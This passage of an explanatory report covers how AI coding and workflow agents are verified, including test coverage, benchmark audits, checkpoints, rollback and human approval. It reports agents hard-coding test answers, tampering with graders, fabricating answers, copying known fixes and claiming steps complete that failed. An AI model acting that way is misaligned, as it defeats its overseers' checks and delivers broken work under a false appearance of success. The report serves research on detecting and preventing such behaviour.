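Carlini's experience with Linux comes closest to a comparison, since the same agents were stuck with one all-or-nothing test and made progress once a new test helped them locate each fault. This suggests the form of feedback matters a great deal, though it is a single before-and-after observation. He had also tried earlier models on the compiler project. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, so tests probably don't make up for a model that is too weak for the task.

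A fair experiment would give the same model the same tasks and budget, with and without test results. The budget matters because running tests and making repairs uses tokens, which an agent without test results could use for fresh attempts. Reddy and colleagues compared an airline agent with and without gates, but the gates also prevented the mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gates' messages. For coding agents, researchers would also have to grade the finished programs with tests the agents had never seen. An agent that keeps repairing its code until the visible tests pass will do well on those tests even if the program is wrong elsewhere.

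## Why an agent can pass the tests and still be wrong

A faulty payments gate can pass its test suite for three reasons. The suite may contain no payment to Hartmann's second account, so nobody notices that the gate ignores that account. One of the tests may be wrong. For example, if it requires the gate to block a payment that brings the total to exactly €500, an agent that keeps editing until every test passes will break a correct gate. Or the agent may write code that recognises the test payments and returns the expected answers, which is reward hacking.

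Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) and the code as it stood before the developers resolved the issue. It writes a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes tests the model has not seen.

### Tests that cover too little

A project called SWE-ABS generated stronger tests for the same tasks. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that these tests reject 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents and, by the paper's own count, 18.6% of those from all 39 agents (2,682 of 14,446).

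The stronger tests have faults too, so the true share is uncertain. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches these tests had rejected and judged eight of them correct. Most of the eight had been rejected because a test required a detail the issue never mentioned, such as the name of an internal function. They also found that three of 30 accepted patches were wrong. Of the 55 patches they finally classed as wrong, 32 had failed a test that may check something the issue doesn't require.

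Review by the people who maintain the software can also show what the tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

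Some of these patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others for poor style, which behavioural tests can't detect. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may be different today. Reviewers still seem to want AI-written code to do more than pass tests. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 respondents were less willing to accept refactoring that passed its tests from an AI than from a person, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and had different wording, which may have exaggerated the difference.

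Current models still stop too early when the tests they can see cover too little. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 5 to 15 large programming requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. The agents could often see some public tests, but the result depended mostly on hidden ones. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every public test but got the size of floating boxes wrong. The public tests included only two cases with floating boxes, while the hidden tests had 22.

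Steps that agents reported as complete, with no mention of shortcomings, still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, with failure rates of 26% for such steps and 43% for all its steps. Agents often relied on their own tests, which contained the same misreading of the specification as their code. Successful runs more often compared their results with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program.

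### Tests that are wrong

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that were not in the issue. One task came from a fix for three separate issues, but the task description included only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

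OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That figure corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500. When METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's selection probably explains much of the difference, though 27 is a small sample.

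OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts may be too low. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the full set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

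The agents chose low coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers chose it in 9.4%. Both figures probably understate the problem, since an incomplete solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because their tests were too weak or because it knew the published fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.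 In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which release had introduced the parameter.

An agent can also write the faulty test itself. In a *Multi-step SWE* task about mail servers, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a command's arguments to match its own test, even though a specification in its workspace gave the correct order.

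### Agents that satisfy the test instead of the task

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 difficult programming problems in a folder that contained the tests and the program that runs them. It held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. An agent that only memorises the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

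The detailed results are for models from 2025. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 hard-coded answers to test cases in one problem, Claude Sonnet 4 in three and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, they did so in four, three and two problems respectively. The second sample is very small, but the difference is large and suggests that faulty tests encourage reward hacking, since an agent that can't pass by solving the problem has to cheat or fail.

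Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote a heuristic for 21% of the sound problems, such as code that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for large ones. Three of these heuristics passed the hidden tests too. GPT-5, used as a judge to read the code, was a better detector than the hidden tests. It missed no confirmed case on the sound problems and raised one false alarm, though there were only 12 confirmed cases in all. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They found no clear overall trend in cheating over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that models may now be cheating on harder problems instead.

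ImpossibleBench, published in 2025, uses tests that contradict the instructions. An agent can pass them only by cheating, so evaluators don't need to interpret its code to tell whether it cheated.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcut in the data instead of the tests. Agents built statistical models and tried to improve a public score. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up each one's past values instead of predicting from the other information. This raised the public score but was useless on hidden data about new users or devices. In half the runs, the prompt included a rule against such shortcuts. The table gives the share of runs that two language-model judges classed as reward hacking.

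| Agent's model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low rate is partly due to inactivity, since it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs.

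The column without the rule is open to dispute, because the agents were told to maximise the public score and the training data included the identifier, so the task arguably rewarded and permitted looking up past values. That argument doesn't apply to the column with the rule, where the average was still 54%. Most agents also seemed to know what they were doing. Six of the seven named the shortcut or questioned their method in at least 88% of their runs that both judges classed as reward hacking. The researchers designed the shortcuts to be attractive, so the rates do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Most of these models also already have successors.

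### Why retrying makes a flaw matter more

If a test has a gap, an agent that tries once may never hit it. An agent that a hook sends back after every failure gets many more chances. Suppose that each attempt has a probability $p$ of being correct and a probability $w$ of being wrong but passing, and that attempts are independent. The chance that the agent ends with a wrong answer that passed, within $n$ attempts, is

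$$\frac{w}{p+w}\left(1-(1-p-w)^n\right).$$

On a hard task with $p = 5\%$ and $w = 2\%$, a single attempt gives a false pass 2% of the time. Allowing up to 20 attempts raises that chance to 22%. It also raises the chance of a correct result from 5% to 55%, so retrying is often worthwhile. But retrying replaces many visible failures with passes, and two in seven of those passes are wrong.

On an easy task, with $p = 90\%$ and $w = 1\%$, retrying hardly matters, because the agent usually succeeds before it finds the gap in the test. On an impossible task, where $p = 0$, every pass is false, and with $w = 2\%$ a hundred attempts produce at least one false pass 87% of the time. A real agent may produce false passes more often, because it reads the error messages and learns which cases the test contains.

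Training with tests as the reward applies the same selection to the model itself. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) studied one of its models during such training. The model passed 60% of the time overall and 72% of the time when it retrieved an existing solution, so training would tend to reinforce retrieval. When it tampered with the tests, it passed only 47% of the time, in an environment the team had already made harder to exploit.

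### Defences and their costs

Some defences keep the agent away from the tests, and others make the tests harder to satisfy without doing the work.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can't write to | Changing or deleting tests | Somebody else has to correct a faulty test |
| Grading in a separate environment | Tampering with the test program or the recorded score | Someone has to specify which files to copy across, and a missing file can fail good work |
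| Hidden tests | Fitting the code to known cases | The agent gets less feedback and may fail over a requirement that nobody stated |
| Inputs that vary | Storing the expected answers | The tester needs a trusted way to calculate the new answers |
| A rebuild from source | Substituting a ready-made program | Building takes time and has to work on the grading machine |

*Multi-step SWE* uses all five. Its developers attacked their own grader, the software that runs the tests and awards the score, and added a check after each attack that succeeded. In one attack, a cryptographic function returned stored answers and appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times faster for a genuine reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

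A small set of hidden tests can miss errors. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs would pass ten independent hidden tests 60% of the time. Hidden tests also lose their value if the agent gets the result after every attempt, because it can then optimise against them as it does against visible ones. The payments company could let the agent run the visible tests without limit, and run the hidden ones on the company's separate server before the merge. If a change fails there, the company should replace any hidden tests it reveals to the agent.

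A second model can also review the patch, but it misses many wrong patches. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches at three levels of effort, and let them run code. Even the best combination of model and effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. If one passing patch in six is wrong, reviews with those error rates would reduce the share to about one in nine of the patches accepted. The gain is modest, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost only about nine US cents on average. Reviewers did much better in *EvilGenie*, probably because hard-coded answers are easier to spot than ordinary bugs.

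### Automated hardening

Developers can also have language models search for flaws in the grader and repair them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of three agents. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to block the method, and a solver confirms that an honest solution still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker finds no new method or the budget runs out.

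On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, this reduced the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62% to 0%, and the researchers report that legitimate solutions passed as often as before. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, the success rate of known attacks fell from 50% to 39%.

In October 2026, an overlapping team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues) improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first move the grading to a separate environment. The hacker can read the grader's code, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find unaided. A repair has to pass a review, accept a stored set of legitimate solutions, and let a new agent solve the task without help. In the test below, GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, did the hardening, and the stronger Claude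 Opus 5 attacked 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| State of the grader | Attacks without help | Attacks with published methods | Attacks with the grader's code | Normal attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate environment only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After up to 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Same, but repairs not validated | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

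Moving the grading accounted for most of the improvement against published attacks. It did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the grader's code, and such an attacker still succeeded 63% of the time after all the rounds. This is a strong reason to keep the grader's code hidden as well as protected. Without validation, the grader resisted attacks slightly better but rejected far more honest work. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a new, legitimate one because the repair no longer copied a file that the new solution needed.

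Repeated rounds of attack and repair mattered because the hacker found another weakness after each repair. In a task based on a bug in an astronomy program, it first substituted its own tests, then interfered with the function that compares results, and later fabricated answers and ended the tests early. When the researchers instead collected attacks in advance and made a single repair, Claude Opus 5 still broke the task in all three attempts, whereas it failed in all three against the version repaired in rounds.

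The results elsewhere were less consistent. On KernelBench, the success rate of unaided attacks by Claude Opus 5 fell from 93% to zero, but attacks with the grader's code still succeeded 81% of the time. On SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided attacks fell from 71% to 28%, but its normal pass rate also fell, from 92.5% to 84.5%. A company that hardens its own tests should measure both the attack success rate and the normal pass rate.

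In all these tests, and in the teams' audits of five benchmarks, the attackers had instructions to cheat, so the figures measure what a determined agent could do. In the audits, the June paper counts 323 of 1,968 tasks as vulnerable (16%) and the October paper counts 409 of 1,860 (22%), although both report the same 3,632 successful attacks. The vulnerable share is probably around a fifth.

### The case for relying on tests

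Despite these problems, one can still trust tests more than any other signal. The Qwen Team reports that developers widely regard running a test suite as the most reliable reward for this kind of programming task. Tests are easy to run in large numbers and relatively hard to game. The team considers language-model judges easier to exploit as agents improve, and expert reviewers too scarce.

The alternatives to tests do have serious weaknesses. AI reviewers accepted about half or more of the wrong patches, agents often falsely reported success, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their projects had once merged. On the *EvilGenie* problems that were sound, no program with hard-coded answers passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

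The Qwen Team still based the agent's reward on tests but added two safeguards. A model filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and a monitoring system checked how the agent obtained its result. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share passed honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team reported these figures for its own model, but they are good evidence that tests become much more useful when something else checks how the agent passed them.

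This view is right about the comparison, but passing the tests still doesn't prove that the code is correct. A failed test of the payments gate is reason enough to stop a merge until someone finds out whether the gate or the test is at fault. Someone who knows the policy should still read the change after the tests pass, especially if the agent needed many attempts.

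## Pass/fail checkpoints in long tasks

A test suite that misses some errors can still make a long task much more reliable if the agent has to pass it partway through. Suppose the payments assistant closes the company's books each month in 100 steps, such as matching an invoice to an order, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single mistake spoils the result, the chance that all 100 succeed is

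$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

Now suppose the company adds a checkpoint after every step. The check catches 90% of wrong results and never rejects a right one, and the assistant gets one retry. A step then succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the check catches the error and the retry is right. With $p$ for the chance that an attempt is right and $c$ for the share of errors that the check catches,

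$$s = p + (1-p)\,c\,p = 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.99891,$$

and $s^{100}$ is about 90%.

More than nine in ten of the remaining failures come from errors that the check missed, so even unlimited retries would raise success only from 89.7% to 90.4%. A check that caught 99% of errors would raise it to 98% with a single retry. Extra retries help more when the steps are hard. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, all ten succeed 11% of the time without retries. The original check raises this to 56% with one retry and 74% with two.

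*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on dividing tasks, derives an error limit for each part from the failure probability allowed for the whole task. A task with $N$ parts will fail with a probability of at most $\delta$ if the error probability of each part is below $\delta/N$. For 99% success over 100 steps, this limit is one error per 10,000 attempts at each step.

### Errors that cluster or recur

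Real errors are rarely independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a tax decision into five linked parts, and a wrong classification at the start can mislead the agent about the country, rate and exemptions. The paper therefore uses the product of the parts' success rates only as a reference point.

When errors cluster, a task can be more reliable than the product of its per-step success rates suggests. Suppose the assistant makes no mistakes in nine months out of ten, but gets each step wrong 10% of the time in the tenth. The average error rate is still 1%, and 90% of the months succeed without a check. Adding the check raises this only to about 91%, because the months with errors still usually fail.

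A retry is also less useful if the assistant tends to repeat its mistake. If half of the retries fail, success over the 100 steps drops from 90% to 58%. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) shows how often results can repeat. The researchers took 60 failed runs of a small model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A second model read each log, chose one step to change and proposed two alternatives. The agent tried each alternative three times, but the researchers learned as much from one trial as from three. Of the 120 proposals, 65 failed every time, 28 succeeded every time, and only 27 had mixed results. If all the proposals had been equally likely to work, about 80 would have had mixed results.

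### False alarms

A check that rejects right results can do more harm than having no check. Let $f$ be the share of right results that it rejects, and suppose that a second rejection ends the task. Then

$$s = p(1-f)\,\bigl(1 + pf + (1-p)c\bigr).$$

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured both rates for a program that checks shell commands before an agent runs them. On 9,930 commands, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. If the assistant's check had those rates, 29% of the 100-step tasks would succeed, compared with 37% without a check. Two false alarms in a row would occur in about 1% of steps, as often as the assistant makes mistakes.

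Parts of Althoubi's program look only for syntax errors and missing programs. They raised no false alarms and caught half of the errors. With such a check, 60% of the assistant's tasks would succeed, so this weaker check is better than the stronger one if there is only one retry. A second retry with the stronger check would raise success to 84%, provided that each new attempt has a fresh chance of passing. But a fixed rule will reject the same command every time, so the agent has to write it differently.

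Another option is to act only on stronger evidence. The system in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) starts a correction only after its checks report at least two violations, so it ignores a single violation even when it is real. Letting the model check itself repeatedly seems a bad idea. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became worse at recognising correct answers over successive rounds, and their corrections broke more answers than they fixed.

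### Errors that surface late

If the assistant matches an invoice to the wrong order in step 5, the error may not show up in the totals until step 60. The assistant then has to find the original mistake, return to that point and redo the work that depended on it, because retrying step 60 won't help. In *Repairs for Whom?*, the model that read the logs usually chose an early step to repair, with a median of step 5 out of 50.

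Errors can also become harder to recognise as a task proceeds. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied four agents that turned company filings into financial reports. The first extracted figures, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text, and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. The researchers planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, judging without access to the filings, detected 72% of them at the first stage but only 51% in the final report. By then, the third agent might have turned a wrong cost figure into a confident sentence about supply problems.

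They then compared different positions for a program that checked figures against reference values.

| Position of the check | Planted errors left in the final report |
|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% |
| At the end only | 58.4% |
| At all three hand-offs | 16.2% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of placement, although Singh and Pawar claim it does. The checks at the hand-offs passed corrections to the next agent, while the check at the end could only report errors, so it had almost no way to reduce them. In Singh and Pawar's separate detection test, a similar program recognised 67% of the planted errors in the final report, so a final check that could send the report back might have done much better.

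They also conclude that the last hand-off is a poor place for a check, because the check there detected only 10.7% of errors, compared with 75.4% at the first hand-off. But the 10.7% appears to be a share of all 346 planted errors, and only about a quarter of those were still in the text by then. The figure is low mostly because the earlier checks had worked. The experiment is still good evidence for checking figures while they are easy to compare with their source.

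The next agent may fail to repair an error that a check has caught. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, it removed an incorrect figure but the next agent did not insert the correct one. Checkpoints should therefore also verify the revised result.

### Where to put the checkpoints

The most important checkpoint comes just before an action that nobody can undo, because retrying can fix a wrong total but can't recover a payment sent to a thief. Before starting the agent, a company can confirm that its workflow includes such a checkpoint. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a program that converts an agent's workflow into a graph and searches for paths that skip a required step, such as human review between two sensitive actions. Missing human reviews were common in the 18 workflows that the researchers examined. The program can show that no path skips the review, but not that the reviewer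 will notice a problem.

Hand-offs are the next natural place for a checkpoint, since the receiving agent often can't see the original material. Each stage needs its own check. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) checks a coding agent's specification, plan and task list against the existing software before the agent writes any code, and runs tests afterwards. The early checks can catch a plan that relies on a function that doesn't exist. *VReAct* (2026) ties each check to a level of the specification, so a rejection shows which stage failed and the agent doesn't have to start over.

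Elsewhere, the spacing depends on cost. Suppose a check costs as much as $C$ steps and finds every error made since the last check, after which the agent redoes the whole block of $k$ steps. If the error rate per step is $e$, the extra work per step is roughly

$$\frac{C}{k} + ek,$$

which is lowest when $k = \sqrt{C/e}$. For a check that costs as much as one step and an error rate of 1%, the best interval is ten steps, and the checks and repeated work add about 20% to the cost. Checking after every step would double the cost, and checking only after all 100 would nearly triple it.

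Experiments with coding agents support caution about checking every step. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an agent working alone solved 75.5% of its tasks. When it generated three candidates for every step and a verifier chose among them, it solved 76.2% and needed fewer steps, but cost 2.16 times as much. With five candidates, it solved 76.0% and cost 2.32 times as much as the agent alone. *SWE-VERIFIER* recommends verifying only selected steps.

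*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes the same point with a mathematical model in which the check and the retry use tokens from the agent's fixed budget. A check with a high catch rate can still make the result worse if the agent needed those tokens to do the work properly. The need for checks can also change during a task. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models tools that sometimes deteriorate without any visible sign, and finds conditions under which it is best to switch to a more resource-intensive check once a threshold is crossed. The researchers tested this only in simulations.

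### Saved states and rollback

Many programmers use "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of a system's state, which is different from a pass/fail decision. A long task needs both. The software should save the state after a check passes, so that the agent can retry from a point there is reason to trust.

Rewinding the conversation is not enough to undo an agent's work, because the agent may have changed files or started programs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which copies of the whole system, saved after turns that changed files or processes, restored the local state, but rewinding the chat transcript did not. The model's server can also keep traces of an abandoned attempt, because it stores intermediate calculations from text it has already processed to avoid repeating them. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these leftover calculations changed a later decision,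 even though the text of the abandoned attempt was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the stored calculations solved the problem every time.

Some information should survive a rollback. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's conversation and working environment together, but keeps a record of failed attempts so the agent can try something different. A rollback must also leave the ledger behind the payments cap unchanged. If the company restored the ledger to this morning's copy, Hartmann's total would return to zero and the gate would allow another €500.

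A rollback can't reverse a payment that has already been sent. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how this causes duplicate actions. Suppose the assistant pays Hartmann €200 and the computer crashes before saving its state. After the restart, the assistant finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. Banks and other services usually prevent this by giving each request an identifier and ignoring repeats. That works for ordinary programs, which send exactly the same request after a restart. A language model may word the request differently or invent a new reference, and the bank will then treat it as a new payment.

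*ACRFence* proposes using a second language model to recognise such repeats, but does not evaluate an implementation. For payments, a simpler solution is for the gate to calculate the identifier from the supplier and invoice number, so that the assistant's wording does not affect it.

These problems seem to be widespread. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined five agent frameworks and found recurring failures in all of them, including restored agents that relied on outdated information or had no record of their earlier actions outside the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and undoing external effects such as payments is rarer still. The company should therefore hold outgoing payments in a queue, where they are easy to delete, until the checks have passed. Recovering a payment after it has been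 sent may require the recipient's cooperation.

### Retry limits and repeated failure

A failed retry provides information about the cause. Suppose that 80% of caught errors are accidents, which a retry fixes 99% of the time, and the other 20% have a lasting cause such as a missing file, which no retry can fix. If the first retry also fails, the chance that the cause is lasting rises to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 96\%.$$

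Another identical attempt would almost certainly be a waste. On a harder step, where a retry fixes an accidental error only half the time, the chance that the error was accidental is 33% after one failed retry, so several more attempts may be worthwhile. A company can set the retry limit for each kind of step from its own records of how often second and third attempts succeed.

Once the agent reaches its retry limit, the next attempt should be different. The software might return to an earlier saved state, supply missing information, or use a stronger model. If this fails too, the agent should stop and hand the task to a person, along with the last good state, the failed check and a short list of what it has tried. The limit has to cover the whole task as well as each step, because otherwise an agent that alternates between two steps could keep getting new retries.

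The system also has to stop in a safe condition. The assistant can leave its batch unsent and carry on with unrelated invoices, but a drone that fails three attempts to photograph a field still has to fly home, so its retry limit must leave enough charge for the return.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of frequent checking. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The researchers report that single models in earlier experiments went wrong within a few hundred moves.

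MAKER used a separate agent for every move, each running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, a short procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position. The agent returned one move and the new position, which the software passed to the next agent. No agent received the full history, so the prompt stayed short.

For each move, the software collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong answers agree, the right answer reaches a lead of $k$ votes first with probability

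$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

About one in a thousand answers of ordinary length was wrong. At that rate, accepting the first answer would produce roughly 1,000 wrong moves over the whole puzzle. Requiring a two-vote lead would reduce this to about one wrong move, and a three-vote lead would reduce it to about one wrong move per thousand complete runs.

The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were right only around 90% of the time. Discarding overlong or misformatted answers also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which matters because voting depends on errors being independent.

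MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three answers for each move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The researchers estimate that choosing GPT-4.1 mini over the other commercial models saved thousands of dollars. The cost of their method grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, as long as each agent makes one move. If each agent had to make 10,000 moves, the cost would be more than 10,000 times higher according to their formula, because two long answers would almost never match.

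One move took 18 votes to settle. In both wrong answers that the researchers published for that move, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end. Voting eventually corrected the mistake, but its repetition shows that copies of a model can share a misunderstanding.

The result may not carry over to most office work. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the developers' own summary, describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan". The procedure was in every prompt, a few short lists described the whole position, and each move had exactly one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to study long tasks. They also report a promising early test in which agents divided up multiplication problems themselves, but those problems have exact answers too.

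Voting finds the answer that the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves this for independent votes. Voting also requires answers that can be matched, and two correct programs rarely have the same text. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples improved results on a set of programming problems by only 2 percentage points. For the payments assistant, voting could reduce errors in copying an account number from an invoice. If a thief has forged the invoice, however, every copy of the assistant will read the same false number, and the vote will select it.

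### Approval by a person

A person can also make the pass/fail decision. Coding agents have often asked their users to approve individual commands, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic tested whether reviewers notice a dangerous command. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked the command in 937 cases (89%).

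Anthropic's figures for how often the two disagreed make it possible to reconstruct the full results.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Asking a person to review every command the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

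Anthropic was assessing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose company depends on the database. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each side would have blocked. Even so, the gap is large enough that people are very unlikely to be the better check for a stream of routine commands.

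Other evidence is less clear. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not check some file edits.

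Frequent requests also lead people to turn off the checkpoint. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests disabled.

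People seem to pay more attention when the decision is larger and the agent has explained it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, so the higher rate does not measure how many errors they catch, but it suggests that they read the plans.

Splitting a review into small decisions does not always improve it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses the choice mathematically. Every small check has to succeed, and each gets only part of the reviewer's effort, so splitting helps only if it makes each check much easier. If ten independent checks are each 95% reliable, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. An expert who reviews the whole question at once may do better.

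Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the payments company should likewise have a person make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to send the first payment after a supplier changes its bank details. These payments are rare, the loss could be large, and an employee can make checks that the assistant can't make reliably, such as phoning a contact she knows at Hartmann. The approval request should show the old and new account numbers, who asked for the change and why the gate stopped the payment. Her approval should cover only that account and amount, so that the assistant can't change them afterwards, and the payment should wait if she doesn't answer. For a drone, the approval has to come before take-off.

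## Proving in advance that the system stays inside its envelope

A mathematical proof can cover every sequence of payments the assistant might propose, including those nobody has thought of. A test suite tries only a limited number of sequences, and an employee who approves a payment judges only that payment.

Such a proof needs a model of the system and its surroundings, a set of starting states, a property to prove, and a method for proving it. For the payments gate, the model describes what the gate, the ledger and the bank can do. In the starting state, nothing has been paid that day, and the property is that no recipient gets more than €500 in a day. The conclusion holds for the real company only as far as the model matches it.

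### An invariant for the payments cap

The usual method for a program like the gate is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and is false in every bad state. By induction, the system can then never reach a bad state.

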